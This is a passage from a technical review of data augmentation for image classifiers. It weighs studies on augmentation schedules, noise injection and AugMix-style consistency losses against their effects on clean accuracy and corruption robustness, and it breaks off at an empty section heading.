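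Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) found in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* that early training can have lasting effects. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and used flips and crops for only part of that time. Stopping the augmentation after about 100 epochs did not measurably lower test accuracy, even though the networks then fit the unaltered images almost perfectly. Timing mattered more for weight decay, which keeps weights small. Starting it 50 epochs late raised the test error from 5% to 7%, whereas a 50-epoch window of flips and crops helped about equally at any point in training.

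This is only indirect evidence about noise or stylization. Flips and crops hardly conflict with clean images, so a clean phase is unlikely to undo what the network learned from them. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, had also fallen to about a twentieth of its initial value by epoch 100.

### Switching augmentation off partway

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested late removal on a much wider range of augmentations. For each one, they trained CIFAR-10 networks and switched to clean images at points ranging from about a third of the way through training to nearly the end. Turning every picture upside down was very harmful when it lasted throughout training, but doing so for only the first third left accuracy slightly above the plain baseline.

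For many harmful augmentations, the switch only brought accuracy back to the baseline, so the augmented phase had no lasting benefit. With some augmentations, the earliest switch tested was the best, so leaving the augmentation out altogether might have worked just as well. Some of the most helpful augmentations did slightly better without a switch.

Correcting the shift between training and test images cannot explain all the gains, because the gains differed between augmentations with the same affinity. Part of the benefit can come from variety. If training mirrors every picture at first, the unmirrored originals are new to the network when they appear later. Mirroring every image and then turning mirroring off at the right time gave higher accuracy than mirroring a random half of the images throughout training.

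He, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation Revisited*, give a more formal argument for ending on clean images. For a classifier with two classes, trained on augmented data, they derive a bound of the form

clean test loss ≤ clean training loss + O(((V − log δ) / (M · N))^α) + ε,

which holds with probability 1 − δ. V measures the flexibility of the network, N is the number of original images, M is the factor by which augmentation multiplies them, and α lies between ½ and 1. Augmentation shrinks the middle term by raising M, but it tends to leave the clean training loss higher than plain training would. A final clean phase lowers that loss, ideally without losing the benefit of the earlier variety.

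The bound assumes that altered copies of one picture are independent examples, which they are not. It also requires a small ε, which measures how much the gap in loss between clean and augmented images differs between training and test images. He and colleagues assume that this difference is small. The argument is therefore best read as motivation for the experiments.

In those experiments, the final phase of training dropped the strong augmentation but kept flips and crops. It lasted 50 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, at a low learning rate.

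| Clean accuracy | Flips and crops only | Strong augmentation | After the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, Mixup | 75.79% | 78.95% | 80.85% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 75.79% | 79.33% | 80.09% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, AutoAugment | 81.15% | 83.85% | 85.24% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, Mixup | 76.39% | 77.47% | 77.69% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, AutoAugment | 76.39% | 77.83% | 77.98% |

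Longer training alone does not explain the gains on CIFAR-100, although the final phase added epochs. Extending AutoAugment from 400 to 1,000 epochs lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.33% to 78.16%, and a final phase of 200 epochs then raised it to 80.38%. Weakening the augmentation gradually worked no better than removing it at once. Each ImageNet gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, but all the ImageNet networks tested improved.

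Mixup and AutoAugment already raised clean accuracy here, so these results do not show that a final clean phase can reverse a loss of clean accuracy. The closest evidence is from object detection, where a detector built on the Mixup-trained ResNet-50 had a precision score of 67.4, compared with 72.0 for one built on the plain network. The final phase raised the Mixup score to 73.3. He and colleagues suggest that strong augmentation leads a network to neglect informative but less reliable features, such as an object's exact location, and that the clean phase lets it use them again.

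### Fine-tuning after stylized or adversarial images

Geirhos and colleagues did start from a loss of clean accuracy in their stylization experiment, and they also measured robustness after each training phase. In the table, mean corruption error (mCE) is relative to AlexNet's errors, and the last column is the precision of an object detector built on the network.

| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | mCE (lower is better) | Detection |
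|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.13% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary and stylized images together | 74.59% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| The same, then ordinary images only | 76.72% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

The final phase raised clean accuracy by 2.13 points, but it also raised the mCE by 4.5 points, undoing about 60% of the 7.4-point reduction from stylization. The network that beat ordinary training on clean images was therefore much less robust than the one that lost 1.54 points of clean accuracy, so quoting the best figure from each row would be misleading.

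The small gain over ordinary training may come from the extra training. Geirhos and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, trained it jointly on the doubled dataset for 45 epochs, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary images for another 60.

The clean phase removed most of the robustness gained against Gaussian noise and pixelation, but only about a quarter of that gained against contrast changes. For Gaussian noise, joint training had lowered the corruption error by 13.6 points, and 3.9 points of that remained after the clean phase. For pixelation, 1.9 of 15.0 points remained, and for contrast changes, 3.8 of 5.0. This fits the earlier explanation based on fine detail, because noise and pixelation disturb fine detail far more than a contrast change does. The detection score rose further during the clean phase, so some useful features probably survived, although the extra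 training may also have contributed to the rise.

Xie and colleagues ran a similar test with adversarial perturbations before they developed AdvProp. They trained EfficientNets on adversarial images alone for 175 epochs, then on clean images. EfficientNet-B3 reached 78.2% clean accuracy after the adversarial phase. The clean phase raised this by 3.3 points to 81.5%, which was still 0.2 points below plain training. The larger EfficientNet-B7 ended at 84.8%, 0.3 points above plain training.

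Clean fine-tuning recovered nearly all of B3's loss, but some of that recovery may have come from normalization layers readjusting to clean images. Xie and colleagues suspected that the clean phase partly overwrote features learned from adversarial images, so they trained on both kinds of image together with separate normalization layers, which raised B7's accuracy to 85.2%.

### Blur at the start and blur throughout

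Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, compared blurring images early in training with mixing blurred and sharp images throughout. They trained AlexNet for 60 epochs on about 40,000 ImageNet images, grouped into 16 broad classes. In the first schedule, the images were strongly blurred at the start and became sharper every ten epochs, and the last 20 epochs used only sharp images. In the second, half of the images in every batch were strongly blurred.

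The network that finished training on sharp pictures recognized blurred ones hardly better than a network never trained on blur. The network trained on mixed batches recognized pictures across a wide range of blur, about as well as people did. These results are averages over eight runs per schedule.

The features or weights that made the network tolerant of blur must have changed during the 20 epochs of training on sharp images. The amount of blurred data does not explain the difference between the schedules, because the first blurred two-thirds of the training images and the second only half, though much of the first schedule's blur was milder. Running statistics cannot explain it either, because AlexNet has no batch normalization.

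The result may depend on the task. Yoshihara and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones stayed tolerant of blur. For object recognition, however, two other groups had also found that the tolerance did not last.

When robustness matters, the evidence therefore supports keeping some augmented images until the end of training. Rusak and colleagues did this by fine-tuning with noise added to half of the images, and their model lost almost no clean accuracy.

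### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

A schedule can also switch back and forth. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, repeat a cycle of P clean epochs followed by L noisy ones. Counting epochs from t = 0, an epoch is noisy when

t mod (P + L) ≥ P.

With P = 5 and L = 1, the first five epochs are clean, the sixth is noisy, and the cycle repeats. The noise is either Gaussian or impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise. The total number of epochs stays the same, so noisy epochs replace clean ones.

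Their first experiment alternated ten clean epochs with five in which impulse noise affected 65% of the pixel values. A WideResNet's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images dropped sharply at each switch to noise and recovered quickly when clean training resumed, so the latest phase strongly affects a network. In a comparison of seven schedules, including clean-to-noisy, noisy-to-clean and steadily fading noise, the alternating schedule had the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy images. But it outperformed noise-only training on noisy images when training stopped during a noisy phase, so one set of weights may not be best on both kinds of image.

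Switching to noise also changes the size of the weight updates. Late in training, the network fits clean images well and their gradients are small, while noisy images can still produce large ones. Wiemann and colleagues therefore multiply each noisy update by

p = f · (average gradient length in the last clean epoch) / (gradient length of the noisy batch).

If clean gradients had an average length of 0.5 and a noisy batch has a gradient of length 5, then f = 0.4 gives p = 0.04, which scales the noisy gradient to a length of 0.2. A noisy step is always 40% as long as the average clean one.

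The table gives errors for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100. Corruption error here is an average error rate, without division by a reference network's errors.

| WideResNet training | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 25.7% | 52.6% |
| Occasional noisy epochs, f = 0.4 | 24.9% | 47.5% |
| The same, f = 1 | 25.6% | 45.1% |
| The same, f = 2 | 26.9% | 43.5% |
| The same, no gradient scaling | 27.6% | 43.1% |
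| Noise every second epoch, with scaling | 28.3% | 42.3% |
| Noise in every epoch | 43.4% | 50.7% |

With scaling, clean error fell by 0.8 points and corruption error by 5.1. Without scaling, the network was even more robust, but its clean error was 1.9 points higher than with no noise. The factor f works much like the mixture weight, in that larger values increase robustness but lower clean accuracy.

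The gain on clean images is modest. Each error is an average over five seeds with a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the difference is roughly twice its standard error. Wiemann and colleagues also chose f and P partly for their low clean error, which may overstate the gain. But clean error with impulse noise stayed below 25.7% at all ten values of f they tried, so the gain is probably not just chance. They say their main results use P = 5, but the Gaussian figures match those they list for P = 10. Their figures for P = 5 are 25.0% and 46.3%, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

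It is harder to tell whether the alternation itself produced the gain, because at most about a fifth of the epochs contained noise and the scaling made their updates smaller. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues had already done well with a similarly small share of corrupted images in no particular order. None of the seven schedules controlled for this by spreading the same share of noisy images over all batches and giving them the same low weight.

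### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

To explain the effect of noise, Wiemann and colleagues approximate the loss on a noisy image with a Taylor expansion. If pixel value xᵢ changes by δᵢ, then

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value i, and the second derivatives Hᵢⱼ describe its curvature. Gaussian noise has mean 0 and is independent between pixel values, so the slope terms and the mixed curvature terms average out:

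average loss ≈ loss(x) + (σ²/2) Σ Hᵢᵢ.

Training on Gaussian noise thus penalizes curvature, and the network's loss should rise less steeply as an image moves away from the original.

Impulse noise replaces each pixel value with probability q, and the new value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The average change is therefore q(½ − xᵢ), and the average squared change is q(½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²). If one again drops the mixed terms, the result is

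average loss ≈ loss(x) + q Σ gᵢ(½ − xᵢ) + (q/2) Σ Hᵢᵢ(½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²).

The curvature penalty is twice as strong for a black or white pixel value as for mid-grey. The new slope term measures how the loss responds to lower contrast, because impulse noise on average moves every pixel value a fraction q of the way towards mid-grey. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this term as a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input. That is only loosely true, because the sum can be negative, and then a steeper slope lowers the average loss.

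The approximation is also poor for strong noise. A Taylor expansion suits small changes, but the noise in the experiments replaced up to 65% of the pixel values. The mixed terms do not vanish for impulse noise either. They carry a factor of q², which is 0.42 at that strength, and there are far more pairs of pixels than single pixels.

The formulas do not explain why alternation should help, because the average penalty is the same whether the noisy images fill whole epochs or are scattered among clean ones. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that noisy epochs push the network out of sharp minima and that clean epochs keep it from forgetting clean images. Their explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures do not test it.

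### Alternating noise on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 epochs and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) for 30. They also added alternating noise to other augmentations, including VIPAug, a frequency method that shifts the phases, or crest positions, of the waves that make up an image.

| Clean error | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 25.8% | 20.1% |
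| Gaussian noise | 25.5% | 19.5% |
| Impulse noise | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| VIPAug | 28.7% | 19.8% |
| VIPAug and Gaussian noise | 28.6% | 18.9% |
| VIPAug and impulse noise | 28.1% | 20.0% |
| AugMix | 23.8% | 17.8% |
| AugMix and Gaussian noise | 23.7% | 17.5% |
| AugMix and impulse noise | 23.3% | 17.5% |

Impulse noise helped the ResNet-50 more, and Gaussian noise usually helped the ViT more. The less suitable noise sometimes raised clean error, by up to 0.4 points when the ViT also trained with Cutout. The more suitable noise also lowered error on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Error there fell from 63.2% to 61.8% for the ResNet-50 and from 55.9% to 53.8% for the ViT.

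However, the ResNet-50 baseline is weak. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues used had a clean error of 23.9%, lower than the 25.1% reached here with impulse noise. The noise may therefore have partly offset damage from the fine-tuning rather than improved on a well-trained network.

The corruption results for the ResNet-50 are even less reliable. Impulse-noise augmentation lowered its average error on ImageNet-C from 89.1% to 87.3%, but Benz and colleagues measured only 60.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The baseline here also misclassified 79% of images with altered brightness, normally one of the easiest corruptions. The test images were probably prepared incorrectly. For the ViT, Gaussian-noise augmentation lowered the corruption error from 69.5% to 66.1%.

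VIPAug raised the ResNet-50's clean error by 2.9 points and its corruption error by 0.6, so the model lost clean accuracy without becoming more robust. Adding impulse noise recovered only 0.6 of the 2.9 points. The same method lowered the ViT's clean error by 0.3 points and left the WideResNet's unchanged on CIFAR-100.

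## Consistency losses and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

Most of the remedies described so far train the network to give every augmented image its original label. A consistency loss instead penalizes the network when its predictions for several versions of one image differ, so it does not need the label. AugMix, the best-known method of this kind, uses the label only for the clean version.

### Disagreement between three predictions

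Suppose a network gives three versions of an image the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ over the classes. Their average is M = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one prediction p lies from that average:

KL(p ‖ M) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / Mₖ),

where k runs over the classes. It is zero when p equals M and positive otherwise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of the three values:

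JSD(p₁, p₂, p₃) = [KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M) + KL(p₃ ‖ M)] / 3.

A network with only two classes, frog and truck, might predict (0.9, 0.1) for a clean picture of a frog and (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) for two augmented copies. The average prediction is (0.7, 0.3). The KL divergences of the three predictions from this average are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and their mean, the JSD, is 0.068.

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) gives an intuitive interpretation of the JSD. If we pick one of the three predictions at random and draw a class from it, the JSD is the average information that the class gives about which prediction it came from. With three predictions, the JSD can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. A KL divergence taken directly between two predictions has no upper limit, so a single badly distorted copy could dominate the loss.

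### AugMix step by step

AugMix makes an augmented copy of an image x as follows:

1. Draw three random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
2. Build three chains of one to three random operations each, such as rotating, shearing or shifting the picture or reducing its number of brightness levels. Draw a new strength each time.
3. Apply each chain to x and blend the three results with the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.
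4. Draw a number m uniformly between 0 and 1, and blend the outcome with the original: m · x + (1 − m) · (blended chains).

On average, the original image makes up half of each augmented copy. Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlaps with the benchmark's corruptions, including noise, blur, and changes in contrast or brightness.

Each training step makes two such copies and passes them through the network together with the clean image. The loss is

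−ln p_clean(y) + λ · JSD(p_clean, p_copy1, p_copy2),

where y is the label and λ is usually about 12. In the frog example, the clean image contributes a cross-entropy of −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and the disagreement contributes 12 × 0.068 = 0.81. The augmented copies have no cross-entropy term, so they affect the network only through agreement.

### Does a label on the clean image alone protect clean accuracy?

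A consistency loss may help preserve clean accuracy in two ways. The cross-entropy term is the same as in ordinary training, so it still trains the network to classify images like those in the test set. An augmented copy that no longer shows its class should also do less damage, because its target is the network's own prediction rather than a hard label.

Both points are weaker than they look, because the label still reaches the augmented copies indirectly. As training proceeds, the network's prediction for a clean image approaches the label, and the agreement term then pulls its predictions for the copies towards that label, even when a copy now looks like something else.

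The loss also pulls the clean prediction toward the predictions on the copies. In the earlier example with a shape and a texture feature, noise in the texture feature changes the classifier's score unless its weight on texture is zero. The predictions therefore agree perfectly only if the classifier ignores texture, which lowers clean accuracy from 92.1% to 84.1%. Training on labelled noisy data lowered it only to 86.3%.

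A classifier that recognizes noisy inputs avoided that loss of clean accuracy, scoring 92.1% on clean inputs and 85.3% on noisy ones. Its predictions must therefore differ between the clean and noisy versions of at least 6.8% of the images, and a consistency loss penalizes those differences. So in theory, a consistency loss can lower clean accuracy in a case where training on labelled augmented images need not.

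### Agreement by becoming vague

A network can also make its predictions agree by giving every class the same probability. If it predicts (0.5, 0.5) for all three versions of the frog, the JSD is zero and the cross-entropy is 0.69, so the total loss is lower than the 0.92 for the more confident predictions above. The confident predictions would have the lower loss if the JSD weight were below about 8.7.

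Suppose the clean picture is easy but both copies are unrecognizable, so the network can do no better than (0.5, 0.5) on them. With a weight of 1, the loss is lowest when the network gives the clean picture a 98% probability of being a frog. With a weight of 12, the best probability is only 64%, though the network still picks the right class. Too large a weight should therefore reduce confidence well before it reduces accuracy.

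There is some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues tried three weights on CIFAR-10 in AugMax, their variant that chooses blending proportions adversarially. Clean accuracy showed no trend, at 95.90% with a weight of 1, 95.68% with 10 and 95.88% with 15. Accuracy on corrupted images was 88.89%, 90.67% and 90.30%, respectively.

A moderate loss of confidence can be useful because ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration error, the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. AugMix lowered the average calibration error across four architectures from 5.7% to 3.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images and from 23.0% to 8.5% on corrupted ones. The researchers did not test how much of this reduction comes from the JSD term.

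### AugMix's own experiments

AugMix changes several things at once, so comparing it with plain training cannot isolate the effect of the JSD term. Hendrycks and colleagues added the components one at a time when training a WideResNet-40-2. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| One random chain | 83.0% | 56.4% |
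| One random chain and JSD | 85.3% | 59.2% |
| Blended chains | 86.9% | 60.2% |
| Blended chains and JSD (AugMix) | 88.8% | 64.1% |

The varied operations account for most of the improvement. Blending the chains added 3.9 points on CIFAR-10, and the JSD term then added 1.9. On CIFAR-100 the two contributed about equally. AugMix is therefore a strong method for corrupted images even without its consistency loss.

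This breakdown does not include clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the full method averaged 94.9% clean accuracy over four networks, compared with 94.6% for flips and crops. Accuracy rose from 94.2% to 95.1% for a DenseNet, from 94.8% to 95.1% for the WideResNet and from 95.7% to 95.8% for a ResNeXt, but fell from 93.9% to 93.5% for a plain convolutional network. A version of AutoAugment without the overlapping operations averaged 95.0% without using a consistency loss.

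The ImageNet results look better for AugMix, but training length complicates them:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 76.1% | 80.6 |
| Restricted AutoAugment | 77.2% | 72.7 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 68.4 |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 72.8% | 73.3 |
| AugMix with stylized images | 74.8% | 64.9 |

The AugMix and AutoAugment networks trained for 180 epochs instead of the usual 90. Comparing them with each other is therefore fairer, and it reduces AugMix's gain in clean accuracy from 1.5 points to 0.4. Even that smaller gain cannot be attributed to the JSD term alone, because the two methods also differ in their operations and blending.

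Training on stylized images lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points relative to plain training, but by only 1.3 points when combined with AugMix.

### The same augmentation with and without JSD

A more direct test of the JSD term comes from Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*. Their method combines AugMix with Mixup and noise. It blends two images x and x′ and then perturbs the result:

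(1 + σ₁ξ₁) · (b · x + (1 − b) · x′) + σ₂ξ₂.

Here b is a random proportion, ξ₁ and ξ₂ are random noise, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the noise strength. The method blends the two labels in the same proportion and can also apply the mixing and noise to features inside the network. It treats AugMix copies of the two images in the same way, and a JSD term penalizes differences between the resulting predictions.

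Erichson and colleagues switched the components on and off for a Wide-ResNet-28x2 on CIFAR-100:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| AugMix images | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| AugMix images and JSD | 80.5% | 66.9% |
| AugMix images, Mixup and noise | 80.4% | 68.6% |
| AugMix images, Mixup, noise and JSD (NoisyMix) | 81.3% | 71.9% |
| AugMix images, Mixup and JSD | 82.1% | 69.3% |

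Adding the JSD term raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points with AugMix images alone and by 0.9 points with the full mixture. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 3 points in both cases. This is the best evidence that a consistency loss can help on clean images, but it doesn't isolate the effect of making predictions agree. Without the JSD term, augmented images can affect training only through their labels, so adding the term probably also changed which images the label loss was applied to and how many views the network processed.

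Adding the noise to training with AugMix images, Mixup and JSD still lowered clean accuracy, from 82.1% to 81.3%, but gained 2.6 points on corrupted images. With Mixup but without AugMix images and JSD, the noise lowered clean accuracy from 81.8% to 80.2%. AugMix images and JSD together may therefore have halved the drop, though the experiment cannot separate their contributions.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with NoisyMix reached 77.6% accuracy on clean images and 52.3% on corrupted ones. AugMix reached 77.5% and 48.3%, and plain training reached 76.1% and 39.2%. Erichson and colleagues used publicly available models for this comparison, and the models' training schedules differ.

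The NoisyMix paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions and for small perturbations, the NoisyMix loss is approximately an upper bound on a worst-case loss plus a disagreement term. This helps explain the robustness but doesn't guarantee clean accuracy.

### Labels on the other views

If keeping labels off the augmented copies were essential, putting them back should lower clean accuracy. AugMax comes close to testing this. Its loss is

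½ · [cross-entropy(clean) + cross-entropy(hard copy)] + λ · JSD(clean, AugMix copy, hard copy),

where the hard copy is the one with adversarially chosen blending proportions. So the most difficult of the three views carries a label. Wang and colleagues report the following clean accuracies, in addition to the ResNet-18 results described earlier:

| | Plain training | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|
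| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-2 | 94.78% | 95.67% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-29 | 95.60% | 96.25% | 96.39% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-2 | 76.19% | 77.03% | 76.80% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt-29 | 79.95% | 78.58% | 80.70% |

AugMax did about as well as AugMix in three cases and 2.1 points better in the fourth, where AugMix had lost accuracy. The label on the hard copy evidently did no harm, although AugMax also used the DuBIN normalization layer, which may have offset some damage.

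Clean accuracy depends much more on what the attacker may change. In one comparison, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, AugMax reached 78.52%, against 77.99% for plain training. Accuracy fell to 72.36% when the attacker chose the strength of the operations, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of the blending proportions, and to 56.61% when it chose both.

Some augmentations lower clean accuracy even with a consistency loss. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues combined AugMax with DeepAugment, which lowers clean accuracy considerably on its own. Their ResNet-18, trained with a JSD term and separate normalization layers, reached 64.43% on clean images, 5.4 points below plain training, but its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 30.91% to 46.55%.

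Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, modified a method that applies cross-entropy to the clean image and JSD to a clean, an augmented and an adversarially perturbed view. They applied cross-entropy to the adversarial view instead and kept the JSD term unchanged, so the clean image contributes to the loss only through the JSD term. They augmented the images by changing their contrast, and used 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 ultrasound frames.

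They scored predictions on clean images by the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. On the mammograms and the ultrasound frames, labelling the adversarial view gave a better score than labelling the clean one. On the X-rays, none of the methods with adversarial examples lost clean accuracy, whichever view was labelled. But on the ultrasound frames, the new method was less accurate on clean images than ordinary training.

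These datasets are small, with two or three classes, and the perturbation was adversarial. Still, the results fit the point that training views to agree passes the label from one view to the others. Together with the AugMax results, they make it unlikely that using labels only on clean images protects clean accuracy in AugMix.

### Style transfer on a transformer

The most striking results for a consistency loss involve stylization, which usually lowers clean accuracy substantially. In *How to augment your ViTs?*, Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 and a similarly sized vision transformer, ViT-Small, on ImageNet for 100 epochs. They tested several augmentations, each with and without JSD at a weight of 12.

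One of them was a style-transfer method called StyleAug. It shares its name with the method in Yoo and Yoon's comparison, but it takes the style from another photograph in the same batch. It then blends the stylized image with the original, which makes it much milder than full stylization. The stylized image makes up between 40% and 60% of the blend about 95% of the time.

For the transformer, JSD raised clean accuracy with every augmentation and often raised accuracy on corrupted images by close to 5 points. StyleAug with JSD gave the transformer its highest accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. For the ResNet-50, JSD raised clean accuracy with some augmentations and lowered it with others. RandAugment and AugMix worked better than StyleAug for this model.

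Much of the transformer's gain may come from extra training. JSD needs three views of each image, so Umakantha and colleagues cut the batch from 400 images to 150 to save memory. Over the same 100 epochs, the network therefore received about 2.7 times as many weight updates and processed three times as many views. Vision transformers are hard to train on ImageNet alone, and this one was still less accurate than the ResNet-50 on clean images, so more training could well have helped it.

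JSD also helped when the only augmentation was random cropping, which hardly conflicts with clean images. At least part of its benefit for transformers must therefore come from general regularization rather than from reducing the loss in clean accuracy that corruption-style augmentation causes. The ResNet-50 received a similar increase in updates and views but did not improve consistently, so extra training does not help every architecture equally.

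### Matching AugMix without a consistency loss

*Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) uses no agreement term and obtained better results than AugMix on CIFAR-100. It is a form of Mixup designed to keep the important parts of both pictures. It calculates how strongly the loss depends on each region, selects the important regions of each picture and moves them so that they do not cover one another. The labels are blended according to each picture's share of the mixed image.

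Kim and colleagues applied this to pairs of AugMix images and trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Network passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.86% | 50.92% | 1 |
| AugMix with JSD | 79.55% | 67.78% | 3 |
| Puzzle Mix | 84.05% | 57.54% | 2 |
| Puzzle Mix on AugMix images | 83.50% | 70.09% | 2 |

Puzzle Mix applied to AugMix images is 3.95 points more accurate than AugMix with JSD on clean images and 2.31 points more accurate on corrupted ones, and it uses one fewer pass. So a consistency loss is not needed to combine high clean accuracy with robustness.

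But the clean gain comes from Puzzle Mix, not the augmentation. Adding AugMix images lowered clean accuracy by 0.55 points and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 12.55 points, compared with Puzzle Mix on ordinary images. The remaining loss was small, and the gain from Puzzle Mix more than offset it.

The result does not show that JSD is redundant either, because Kim and colleagues did not add a JSD term to Puzzle Mix. In the NoisyMix experiments, adding JSD to Mixup helped.

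Simpler methods can also match AugMix on ImageNet. *Suppress and Diversify*, the 2026 study of corruption robustness, includes these ResNet-50 results before it applies its own method. It reports the standard mCE and the mCE on ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten newer corruption types.

| | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
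| TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 |

In *Suppress and Diversify*, AugMix gained 0.5 points of clean accuracy, but TrivialAugment and Mixup gained 1.0 and also did better on the standard corruptions. TrivialAugment has an unfair advantage on the standard corruptions because it changes brightness and contrast. On the newer corruptions, Mixup did best and TrivialAugment did slightly worse than AugMix.

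### What the extra views cost

AugMix processes three views of every image during training, so an epoch takes about three times as much network computation as an epoch of plain training. Its ImageNet network was trained for 180 epochs and so processed six times as many views as a plain network trained for 90. AugMix adds no computation at test time.

The increase in actual training time can be smaller. Wang and colleagues timed a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with a single graphics processor:

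| | Seconds per epoch | Relative to plain training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 2,669 | 1.0 |
| AugMix | 3,622 | 1.4 |
| AugMax | 5,264 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial training | 37,162 | 13.9 |

AugMix took only 36% longer, presumably because loading and preparing images takes much of the training time with such a small network. Computation accounts for more of the training time with larger models. Umakantha and colleagues used four GPUs to train with JSD and two to train without it. Erichson and colleagues report that NoisyMix and AugMix require comparable resources to train.

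Several studies trained plain and AugMix networks for the same number of epochs, which at least removes the effect of a longer schedule:

| Dataset and network | Epochs | Plain | AugMix | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28x2 | 200 | 79.0% | 80.5% | +1.5 | Erichson and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 78.86% | 79.56% | +0.70 | Kim and colleagues |
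| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 200 | 77.7% | 77.0% | −0.7 | Erichson and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1,200 | 76.33% | 75.31% | −1.02 | Kim and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100 | 75.69% | 76.75% | +1.06 | Kim and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 90 | 69.83% | 68.06% | −1.77 | Wang and colleagues |

The ResNet-50 gained about a point without the longer schedule, so extra epochs cannot fully explain AugMix's good ImageNet result. But the ResNet-18s lost accuracy with the same method, in one case after 1,200 epochs, which makes undertraining an unlikely cause there. AugMix does not reliably protect clean accuracy, and its effect seems to depend more on the network than on the schedule.

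At equal epochs, AugMix still uses three times as many network passes. Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison at an equal number of passes. Their plain ResNet-50 reached 76.32% on ImageNet after 300 epochs with one view per image, while the AugMix network reached 76.75%, 0.4 points higher, after 100 epochs with three. The two runs followed different training recipes, and the plain figure is the best test accuracy at any point during training, which biases it upward. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, reached 78.60% after the same 300 epochs, so it is a better use of the computation for a user who cares only about clean accuracy.

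## Whether the cost shrinks as models grow

On ImageNet, both AugMix and the wave patterns of Vaish and colleagues lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy but raised a ResNet-50's. Perhaps larger networks handle altered images better, in which case the loss of clean accuracy should disappear as models grow.

### The capacity argument

The case for this view has four steps:

1. Clean accuracy falls because the network applies one rule to clean and augmented images, and that rule is a compromise.
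2. A network that can tell the two kinds of image apart can apply a separate rule to each, so it does not have to compromise.
3. Detecting the kind of image and storing two rules takes extra features and weights, and a larger network has more of both.
4. Training finds this solution if the network has room for it.

The shape and texture example illustrates the first two steps, because the loss disappeared once the weight on texture could depend on the input.

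The role of model size is less certain. Even a small network may have enough capacity to handle one kind of noise, since Mummadi and colleagues adapted a network to one kind by retraining only its normalization scales and shifts. Size could matter more when the training images contain many kinds of corruption.

A network with plenty of room may also fail to learn the right rules, as Raghunathan and colleagues' adversarially trained networks did.

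Large networks can memorize more of their training images, so they have more to gain from added variety. If the loss does shrink with size, this gain could be the reason, rather than separate rules for clean and augmented images. It could offset a conflict between the two kinds of image that is just as severe as in smaller networks.

A "larger" model usually has more weights, more training images and more pretraining, and each of these can separately affect the loss of clean accuracy. Pretraining, for example, seems to be the main reason Rusak and colleagues' noise training lowered clean accuracy so little.

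### Points lost and errors added

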